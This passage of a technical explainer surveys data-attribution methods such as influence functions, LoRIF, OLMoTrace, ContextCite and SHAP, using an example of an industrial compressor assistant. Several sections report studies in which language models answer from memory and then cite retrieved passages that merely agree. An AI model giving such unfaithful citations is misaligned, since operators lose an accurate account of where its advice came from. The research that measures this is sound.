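Scoring every example and adding up the scores does not solve this. If the developer had split the simulations into 600 tiny runs with the same total strength, the estimate for each run would be almost exact, but the estimates would still add up to −0.12. Measuring each removal perfectly would give about the same total, because each measurement leaves the other 599 runs in place. Removing two sources makes the gap larger. Without simulations and history, only the manual is left and the slope rises by 1.2, while the influence estimates for the two removed sources add up to 0.12.

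*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies this case and gives dividing credit among data sources as one reason to care about it. Across many kinds of groups in real data sets, the estimated effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual ones, even where the errors were large. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises only under certain conditions. A good correlation is useful to an auditor with a few hundred groups, but an auditor with three sources has only three numbers to rank, and the fit above shows that two of them can tie when they should not.

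Adding a second-order term helps when the model is simple. In the one-weight fit, it changes the estimates to −0.192, +0.312 and −0.132, all closer to the true values. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) reports the same improvement for linear models across group sizes. For deep networks, neither first-order nor second-order estimates correlated significantly with the true effect of removing a group.

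### What deep networks add

The derivation assumes that training reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. But the loss of a deep network has many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of any of them. A network trained without the archive might settle in a different valley and compute its recommendations differently, which an estimate based on slopes and curvature in the present valley cannot predict.

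At such a stopping point the Hessian often has zero or negative curvature in some directions, so its inverse doesn't exist or isn't meaningful. Researchers usually replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction (Zhu and Cangelosi). The inverse of $G + \lambda I$ always exists, but the formula then estimates a slightly different quantity. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that earlier work showed such changes shift the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out.

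A source's influence also depends on training order. Suppose the developer trains the one-weight network for only three steps, one per source, starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. In the order simulation, history, documents, the final slope is 1.326, and skipping the documents would lower it by 0.186. In the reverse order, the final slope is 1.404, and skipping the documents would lower it by only 0.084. With the same data, the manual has more than twice the influence when it comes last, because when it comes first the two later steps overwrite most of its contribution.

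Trajectory methods take this into account by following a small change through every later step of training. For an example used at step $t^*$, the first-order effect on the final weights is proportional to

$$\Bigl[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Bigr]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ the curvature at step $t$ and $T$ the last step. In the reversed order above, this product is $0.7 \times 0.4$, which is how the manual's initial contribution of 0.3 shrinks to 0.084.

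Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with real retraining. They removed an example from the one step that used it, replayed the rest of the training unchanged, and measured how well the estimates ranked the true effects, using the Spearman correlation (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation). Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation for the small language model GPT-2 from 0.480 to 0.842 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest.

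The remaining error grew with the step size and with the number of training steps left after the example. Developers of industrial models typically pretrain on broad data and then fine-tune on one plant's records, so the estimates should be least reliable for the simulations and textbooks that came first.

Even retraining the network without a given example gives only a noisy measure of that example's influence, since a new random starting point can change the result more than the missing example does. When they evaluated attribution software in *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to turn off the random parts of training and use high-precision arithmetic to detect the small effects of removing single sequences.

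Near-duplicates weaken the signal further. An archive that stores a pressure reading every second contains thousands of almost identical windows. Removing one of them barely changes the trained network, because it learns the same thing from the neighbouring windows.

### How the methods reach large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For Prometheus, the distillation network with 1.6 million weights, that is about 2.6 trillion entries, or ten terabytes at four bytes each. For a language model with 7 billion weights it is about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can store the matrix, let alone invert it. The available methods differ in how they avoid working with the full matrix.

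Some of them compute only the product of the inverse with one gradient. LiSSA does this with a series of repeated multiplications. In the one-weight fit it would replace division by 10 with

$$0.05\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.1 .$$

Each term costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that accurate results often take thousands of terms.

The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the error signal that comes back to it. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one small matrix for each. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights and a curvature matrix of 5.6 trillion entries, but the two small matrices together have about 10 million. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. A refined version, EK-FAC, adjusts the estimated curvature in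 each direction. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

K-FAC makes the curvature manageable, but a search for influential examples still requires the gradient of every training example. Projection methods compute each gradient once, compress it with a random matrix that roughly preserves the angles between gradients, and store the result. Tracing a recommendation then requires computing one new gradient and comparing it with the stored ones.

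The stored gradients take up a lot of disk space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports 575 gigabytes for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, and a training set of about 233,000 examples. LoRIF compresses the projected gradients further by treating each one as a table of numbers and storing it as the product of one column and one row. For the layer described above, this replaces the 36,864 numbers in a 96 by 384 table with 480. LoRIF also keeps only the few hundred or few thousand directions in which the curvature is largest. On OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, these two steps reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 gigabytes and the time to score 1,000 questions from 782 to 36 seconds, with slightly worse results. With larger projections, LoRIF gave better results than the older method and still used less than half the storage.

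Li and colleagues applied this to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, leaving the much larger pretraining corpora to future work. To check the scores at this scale, they trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured whether the answer became more likely. This tests the effect of adding data to a finished model, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. They also tested actual removal on GPT-2, which takes little compute to retrain. In one of these tests, they removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40.

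A study's model size can give a misleading impression of how much training data was scored. Liu and colleagues scored training data for models with up to 110 billion weights, but each run covered only 512 training sequences. On GPT-2, again with 512 sequences, their best estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects of removing training data. The evidence is weaker for large training sets than for small ones, where the high correlations were found.

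A third approach is to train many networks on random subsets of the data, record the answer each one gives, and solve for a score per example that explains the differences. This avoids the assumptions about valleys and convergence, but it assumes that the effects of examples can be added together, which is not true in the one-weight fit. Training so many networks also takes a lot of computation. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the retrained networks with small adjustments to the internal activity of one finished network, each fitted to imitate the effect of training on one subset. With 1,000 subsets it covers about 11.4 million examples, by assuming that only a few dozen examples matter for any one answer. That assumption is plausible for an obscure fact, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the archive matters, since the archive's influence may be spread thinly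 over a million readings.

Researchers often grade attribution methods by how well the summed scores predict the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that this grade cannot evaluate the attribution for one specific trained network, such as the one a plant runs.

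For a question about three sources, the simplest method, retraining the network without each source in turn, may be the best. This takes three retrainings for each random seed, while measuring every example separately takes millions. It also avoids all the approximations above. Retraining looks feasible for a network the size of Prometheus but not for a model with 70 billion weights, for which only the estimates remain.

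### Whether high scores find the relevant data

A high influence score could belong to a page that taught the network about surge or to one that merely mentions compressors. To test for this, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed from the training corpus every sentence they could find that had it. They then trained one GPT-2-type network on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, using up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If only the first network learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it. Finally, they computed influence scores and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

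On average the right sentences scored higher, but the success rate depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten had the relevant construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 percent. For facts it was at most 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in the other.

The remaining sentences were often related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a network learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The relation was weaker for facts. In the network trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the sentences, 22 percent, overlapped with these groups and were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues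 attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short fragment a lot of weight.

For facts, then, high scores mostly go to data that shares a name with the answer. The scores may still be right, because sentences about Paris alone may make "Paris" a more likely answer. The experiment did not test this by retraining without the highest-scoring sentences. It did find that accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent after Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they found that named both halves of a fact, along with many that named only one. Much of the network's accuracy apparently came from indirect evidence rather than from sentences that stated the facts. A network could retain the 10 percent rule in the same way after its developer deleted the manual. The experiments used small networks and one random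 seed each, and bigger models may behave differently.

BM25, a simple keyword search that ranks texts by the rare words they share with a question, did better than every influence method on reflexives, making no mistakes. It did worse than the best influence method on facts.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt about indirect evidence by using invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on documents about fictitious functions and sorting rules. Pretraining could not have taught the model these facts, so the documents that stated a fact were its only possible source. The researchers then varied one property of the data at a time and measured what fraction of the right documents the scores recovered.

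TRAK, a widely used projection method, recovered about 90 percent of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in only one, but less than 10 percent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70 to 45 percent under the same change. Adding documents that looked like the test question but were about something else reduced TRAK's rate to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method recovered more than 32 percent. BM25 did well throughout because it could match each function's unique name.

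Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Only a few words in a typical document state the fact, and averaging over all the words dilutes their signal. The usual loss makes this worse, because the gradient for a word that the network predicts with probability $p$ contains a factor of $1-p$. At 99 percent confidence, that factor shrinks the gradient a hundredfold, so the method could barely detect what the network had learned best. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using a loss based on the odds $p/(1-p)$, and scored each document by its ten strongest words. In one setting, these changes raised the share of the right documents recovered by a simple comparison of gradients from 1 percent to 100 percent.

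They also tested the new loss by retraining on an existing set of facts from outside their benchmark. Deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the network's accuracy by 8 percent with the old loss and 40 percent with the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 to 46 percent. This is better evidence than the recovery rates because it measures the effect of removing the documents. Scores published before this correction may therefore have missed the most important documents. The tests covered only single-token answers after fine-tuning on one task, which is very different from a paragraph of advice based on both manuals and readings.

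An engineer could use one method from Sindlinger and colleagues with little extra work. For reflexives and one other construction, ranking training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone did not work. The researchers had to subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence that was otherwise the same. For the compressor, this means comparing the influence on "open the recycle valve" with the influence on "leave the recycle valve closed", so that whatever the two answers share cancels out.

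### Deleting or correcting the data with high scores

If an engineer suspects that a recommendation came from the manual and wants to change the network's behaviour, a ranking of pages is useful only if changing the training data based on it changes that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this approach on four open language models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, studying how the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They selected 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples by influence score, either deleted them or counted them double, and trained again with the data in the same order.

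The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Changing how strongly the examples counted produced no regular pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The retrained models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when the new answers were confident. Rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way had a smaller effect.

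This suggests that influence scores can show where to intervene even when they predict the effect of deletion badly. If the manual contains an outdated margin, correcting the number and retraining may improve the advice more than deleting the page. But if the rewritten page fixes the advice, that is only weak evidence that the original page caused the error, because the new page adds information that the old one lacked.

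### Searching the training text for the same words

Another kind of tracing searches the training data for the network's words, without using gradients. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes their training data. The system searches several trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. A gradient method would take far more computation, because it would first have to compute a gradient for every document in such a corpus.

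*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes the steps of a closely related program. Starting at each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data, and drops runs that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the frequencies of the words in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, since a rare combination is less likely to match by chance. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run it keeps. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping runs, so a highlighted passage may never have occurred as a whole in the training data.

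A match shows that a document supports the recommendation in the sense that it contains the same words. It also proves that the document was in the training data, which an ordinary citation does not. But it doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. "Open the recycle valve" must appear in the manuals of hundreds of compressors, and the network might have given the same advice even if any one of those manuals had been left out of the training data.

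The matches may also fall mostly outside the decision, which is the part of the answer an operator acts on. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model with 32 billion weights that made moral judgements and gave reasons for them. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and only about 1 percent in the decision itself. Decisions are usually short, which explains some of this difference.

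Failing to find a match proves little, because small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the text into short pieces that many other files also contained, so the true source no longer ranked first. The system did well on snippets of 7 tokens and badly on those longer than 15. Industrial text has the same problem because each plant gives its valves and instruments its own tag numbers. If the network learned a procedure from one plant and repeated it with another plant's tags, the text would break up in the same way.

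### Sensor readings and mixed data

Verbatim search is of little use for sensor data, because a forecast pressure rarely repeats a stored one exactly, and a match would not show that the forecast came from that reading. Influence functions avoid this problem because they use a loss and its gradient, which exist for a window of pressure readings as well as for a sentence. They also work for physics that the developer wrote into the objective, because the term $\lambda r^2$ is part of the loss and can be removed by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

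Comparing scores across kinds of data is harder. Training a network on all three sources adds up a squared error for pressures, a loss for predicted words and a penalty for broken equations, and the developer chooses how much each counts. In the one-weight fit, counting the simulated examples twice would double their strength from 6 to 12 and move the slope to 1.875. The scores should reflect this real change in influence, but it means that a ranking of sources partly depends on the developer's settings.

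Scaling all gradients to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, would hide these differences and could create new ones. In their experiments it favoured short fragments, which make up most of the text in maintenance logs. The results on near-duplicates also raise a concern for archives, where overlapping windows repeat the same event far more than 50 times. Most of the tests used text or images, so their success rates may not apply to a network that processes a plant's instrument readings.

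### Without the vendor's training data

Most plant operators will buy their assistant from a vendor, and every method so far requires the training data. Zhang and colleagues studied what outsiders can do when they have that data but the developer withholds other information, such as the weights or details of the architecture. The outsider trains a substitute network, called a proxy, on the same data and analyses it in place of the original. This worked fairly well when the proxy belonged to the same family of architectures, even if its size differed. A proxy from a different family failed, even when the outsider could query the original and train the proxy to imitate its answers. Even an untrained network gave scores that contained some information.

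In all these scenarios the outsider has the full training set. Zhang and colleagues assume this deliberately, because attribution assigns scores to training examples and is not defined without them. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. An operator might learn from a summary that the vendor used compressor manuals, but computing the gradients needed for attribution requires the text of the manuals.

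The operator does have one part of the training data, the plant's own records. If the vendor fine-tunes a finished model on them, the operator can request the version from before fine-tuning and ask both versions the same questions. Because the records came last, the difference between the two answers is their actual effect in that training run, and the operator can measure it without gradients or access to the weights. The comparison does not show how the simulations and manuals that the vendor used earlier affected the answers.

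Operators can also check whether their documents were used in training. Using an idea from Yu and colleagues, they could add a harmless invented fact, such as the name of a supplier that doesn't exist, to a file before handing it over. If the assistant later knows the name without being shown the file, it was trained on the file, but this isn't evidence that the file affected any particular piece of advice.

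The operator depends on the vendor to run the test for the vendor's own sources. A purchase contract could require the vendor to retrain the network without a named source, or to estimate the effect of removing it if retraining costs too much. The contract could also require the vendor to report how the advice changes in situations that the operator supplies. The operator should choose these situations before the vendor runs anything and include some in which the sources disagree, because removing one of several agreeing sources may not change the advice.

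## Telling remembered knowledge from supplied documents and sensor readings

An operator who cannot retrain the vendor's network can still change one supplied page or sensor reading and ask the question again. This takes seconds, requires neither the training data nor the weights, and measures how much the recommendation depends on that input. Interpreting the result is harder, because a network that receives a page of the compressor manual may also have been trained on that manual.

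### Editing a page and deleting it

Suppose the operator attaches the page with the 10 percent rule. To find out whether the advice depends on it, an engineer changes the figure on the page to 15 percent and asks again. At the present margin of 8 percent this would show nothing, because 8 is below both limits and both versions of the page call for opening the valve. The engineer has to run both versions with a flow reading at which they disagree, such as 5,600 cubic metres per hour:

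$$\frac{5600-5000}{5000} = 12\%.$$

The right advice is now to wait with the original page and to open the valve with the edited one. If the network's advice changes with the page, it took the limit from the page. If the network advises waiting both times, the limit came from somewhere else, perhaps a copy of the manual in the training data or records of operators who followed the 10 percent rule.

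Deleting the page is easier, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The network may not have used the page at all, or it may have used the page at first and a remembered copy after the deletion. Running both tests distinguishes most of the possibilities.

| How the network uses the page | Page deleted, margin 8% | Figure edited to 15%, margin 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Has no other source for the rule | Advice may change | Changes from wait to open |
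| Ignores the page and uses memory | Still open | Still wait |
| Follows the page, with memory as a fallback | Still open | Changes from wait to open |
| Uses the page unless it contradicts memory | Still open | Still wait |

Neither test can tell a network that ignores the page from one that reads it but rejects any figure that contradicts its memory.

### How an assistant produces a citation

The assistant usually finds the page itself, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cuts the documents into short passages in advance, and a search program sends the best matches to the language model with each question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a typical RAG system for *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, used the keyword search BM25 to find 30 candidates for each question, and had a second program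 choose the best five.

Some systems add citations after the model has answered, by searching for passages that match the answer. Such citations cannot show how the model arrived at it. In other systems the model writes the citations itself. It predicts a marker such as "[2]" the same way it predicts the words around it, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the marker points to the passage that influenced those words.

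Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the claim. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree. The output looks the same as when the model takes its answer from the passage.

To detect it, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to a different document. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text supports nothing, so a model that cites documents for their content should not cite that text. When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it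 was a random document, 57 percent if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

The abstract presents the 57 percent as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the experiment measured only how often a planted phrase led to a citation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, and added a control run without the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of these documents after planting, but it cited all of them without planting, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

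Khan and Bhuyan added four words of a model's answer to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. This moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia question sets, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After four words of that answer were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other developers had made by training the same base model further with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, although the study could only detect differences of about 7 percentage points or more.

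These results show that word matching can determine where a citation goes, but they don't show where the answer came from, because the original article was still among the passages and the model may well have read it.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the cause. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to write a citation. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", an early part of the network registered that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Copying the activity at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activity at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences. Strengthening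 the parts involved in citing by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. The experiments used short questions about single facts, but they show that a model can decide what to cite largely separately from what to answer. In a plant, a page could earn a citation because it has the compressor's tag number on it.

### Deleting many sentences at once

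Researchers can also ignore the model's own citations and measure which passages affect the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting random sets of sentences. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer with the remaining sentences. ContextCite computes $p(v)$ for a few dozen random deletions and fits

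$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The logarithm turns a probability between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, which suits a linear formula better. The fitting procedure, the lasso, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This relies on the observation that only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement, and it saves a lot of computation. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs.

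Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on question answering and news summaries with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Deleting the sentences with the highest scores lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting the sentences chosen by four other methods. One of these methods uses attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from earlier words. It did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. It needs only one run, while ContextCite needed 64 in the experiments in *Tokengeist* (2026).

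A linear formula handles repeated facts poorly. Suppose the manual gives the 10 percent rule in two places, and the model advises opening the valve with a probability of 95 percent if either copy is present, but only 50 percent if both are missing. Without the lasso's penalty, the best linear fit to the four combinations gives both copies the same positive score. These scores correctly mark both copies as relevant, but for the test an engineer is most likely to run, deleting one copy, the fit predicts a probability of 90 percent when the true figure is still 95.

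If the model answered from memory, ContextCite should in principle attribute the answer to no sentence. The editing test can check whether ContextCite does this.

### How often the answer comes from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the editing test on six open language models, giving each 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages per question. Whenever an answer and its passages shared a number, usually a date, they replaced the number throughout the passages and asked again. They counted an answer with the new number as coming from the passages and one with the old number as coming from memory.

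The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it mostly rose with size, reaching 13.3 percent at 14 billion weights. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

The rate also rises with the size of the edit. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, it was 4.6 percent when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent for 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. An engineer who changes the 10 percent rule to 15 percent is therefore more likely to see the assistant follow the page than one who changes it to 150 percent.

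In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model's answer contained the edited number, the number from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong. An operator would welcome such an answer if the assistant had been given an outdated manual. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them raises the share of answers from memory from 13.3 to 20 percent.

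The first version of the test edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage about 2029 could still be headed "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Similarly, an edited manual can still contain the old rule in a worked example that gives the minimum flow as 5,500 cubic metres per hour without mentioning 10 percent. Searching for the figure doesn't solve the problem, because it also finds passages that don't state the rule. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of documents that repeat a fact, removed every block of text that contained the fact's key phrase. Only 27.5 percent of the additional blocks this removed overlapped with a known copy of the fact.

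Abbas and colleagues used the results of the editing test as labels to compare ten methods of detecting answers from memory that need less computation. They rated each method by how often it gave a claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried it on. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a deletion removes support from every possible number at once, while an edit forces a choice between two.

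Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim also scored close to 0.5. Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is convincing for ordinary use, but in the experiment the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory, and a program that compared the numbers would have detected the mismatch. The result therefore also reflects how poorly the programs handle a changed number.

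The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79. They mostly detect whether the model already knows the answer. When given contradicting passages, the 7-billion-weight model answered from memory on 13.2 percent of the 220 claims it could produce without any passages, and on 2.9 percent of the other 205. Prior knowledge makes an answer from memory more likely, but the model still followed the edited passage on 191 of the 220 claims it knew. Across all models, at least 55 percent of the warnings would have been false alarms at the best setting.

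The editing test has a related limit, which is that it creates a disagreement between page and memory that was absent from the original question. If the page is changed from 10 to 15 percent and the network then answers 15, it may still have answered the original question from memory, because the page and its memory both gave 10 percent.

### What shifts the balance between page and memory

Studies of such conflicts differ on how often models follow the text they receive. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results. In a 2021 study, models kept their remembered answer in 47 percent of cases after researchers swapped a name in the text. In a 2024 study, models followed the text in 96 percent of cases when it contained a fluent argument for the false answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

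Models can also follow an incorrect document too readily. *ClashEval* (2024) tested models on questions where either the supplied text or the remembered answer was wrong. GPT-4o followed the text in 90 percent of cases where only the text was right, and in 61 percent of cases where only its remembered answer was right. For that year's Claude Opus, the figures were 90 and 31 percent.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that make a false claim, such as naming the wrong capital city, and then ask about it. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one group of Ministral models rely more on it. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer.

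Wording mattered even more. Replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of ... is" changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of answers based on the text from 29 to 93 percent in one older model, but lowered it in several newer models.

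The result of an editing test therefore applies only to the wording and neighbouring passages that the engineer used. If operators ask short questions and the search program returns five pages, the test has to use short questions and five pages too.

According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a survey of one group's research, supplied text influenced models' answers least on facts that change over time. This is a particular concern because such facts, including surge limits after a change of wheel and procedures revised after an accident, are the main reason to supply current documents.

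When a model answers from memory, an accurate citation would name a training document. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) and *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describe ways to train models to do this. Huang and colleagues give every document a permanent identifier, train the model to associate facts with identifiers, and then teach it to put the identifiers in its answers. An operator could use the identifier to find the manual to look at. But the model predicts the identifier from the same weights it uses to answer, and a model that has seen three revisions of a manual could name the wrong one. Checking the citation would require the retraining experiments of the previous section, because the question comes with no page to edit.

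### Scores for sensor readings

An engineer cannot delete a sensor reading as easily as a page, because a network with 38 input channels needs 38 numbers. SHAP, the most common method based on Shapley values, replaces missing readings with values from a baseline, usually a sample of past records. If $x$ holds the current readings, $\mu$ is the baseline and $S$ is the set of sensors whose current readings stay in place, SHAP uses

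$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

the network's average output when the other sensors take baseline values. It then applies the Shapley formula, with sensors in the role of sources.

Correlated sensors make the scores hard to interpret. Suppose two meters measure the same flow, and their shortfalls from the required margin, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both now 2 points. Network A calculates the valve opening from the first meter alone, as $2x_1$. Network B uses both meters and calculates it as $x_1 + x_2$. The meters have always agreed, so the two networks would have given the same advice on every record in the archive, and both now recommend an opening of 4 percent. With a baseline shortfall of zero, the scores of the two meters are 4 and 0 for network A, and 2 and 2 for network B.

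The difference is real, because a failure of the second meter would affect only network B. But SHAP had to feed the networks a combination of readings that the plant has never produced to reveal it. Such combinations of flow, pressure and speed can be physically impossible, and the network's output for them may be meaningless.

Another version of the method replaces missing readings only with values that fit the remaining ones. Either meter then determines the other, so $v$ is 4 with one meter or both, and each meter scores 2 in both networks. Network A's second meter therefore gets half the credit, although the network never uses it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring such inputs as a group. A shared score of 4 for the two meters would be correct in every case,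 but it would not show which meter to repair first.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on correlation and applies to every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the current output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity requires that, when a network just adds up a separate function of each reading, each reading gets the score it would have if its function were the whole network.

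The problem appears even with one input. Take a network that recommends a valve opening from the flow alone, with a baseline flow of 6,000 and a current reading of 5,400. Completeness fixes the score at $f(5400) - f(6000)$. Suppose two networks both recommend 0 percent at 6,000 and 4 percent at 5,400, but at 5,300 one recommends 5 percent and the other 3. The flow reading has a score of 4 in both, so an operator can't tell from the score whether a further fall in flow would open the valve more or start to close it.

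The theorem extends this to many inputs under two assumptions. One is that the readings vary continuously around the current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The other is that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which holds for ordinary neural networks of moderate size. Then for any two behaviours near the current reading, some network with one and some network with the other receive the same score. Any rule for inferring the behaviour from the score satisfies

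$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule is guaranteed to detect one behaviour at least 90 percent of the time, the highest guaranteed rate it can have for recognising the other is 10 percent. A rule that ignores the score can achieve the same guaranteed rates.

This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the networks that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard data sets by moving each input slightly up and down and recording how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether an increase in an input would raise the output and at finding inputs that had little effect. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tables of numbers but not on images.

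Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by running it many times. For the compressor, an engineer could lower the flow from 6,000 to 5,000 in steps of 50 and record the recommended opening at each step. A simulator can supply matching pressures and temperatures so that the inputs describe possible states of the machine.

Even a perfect account of how the advice depends on a reading does not show whether the network applied a physical law or a historical pattern. Suppose the discharge pressure has a high attribution score and a small rise in pressure changes the advice. A network that calculates the surge margin would use the pressure, and so would one that compares the present readings with those before past shutdowns. Near the conditions in the archive, both would respond to the pressure in much the same way.

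### The model's own account of its reasons

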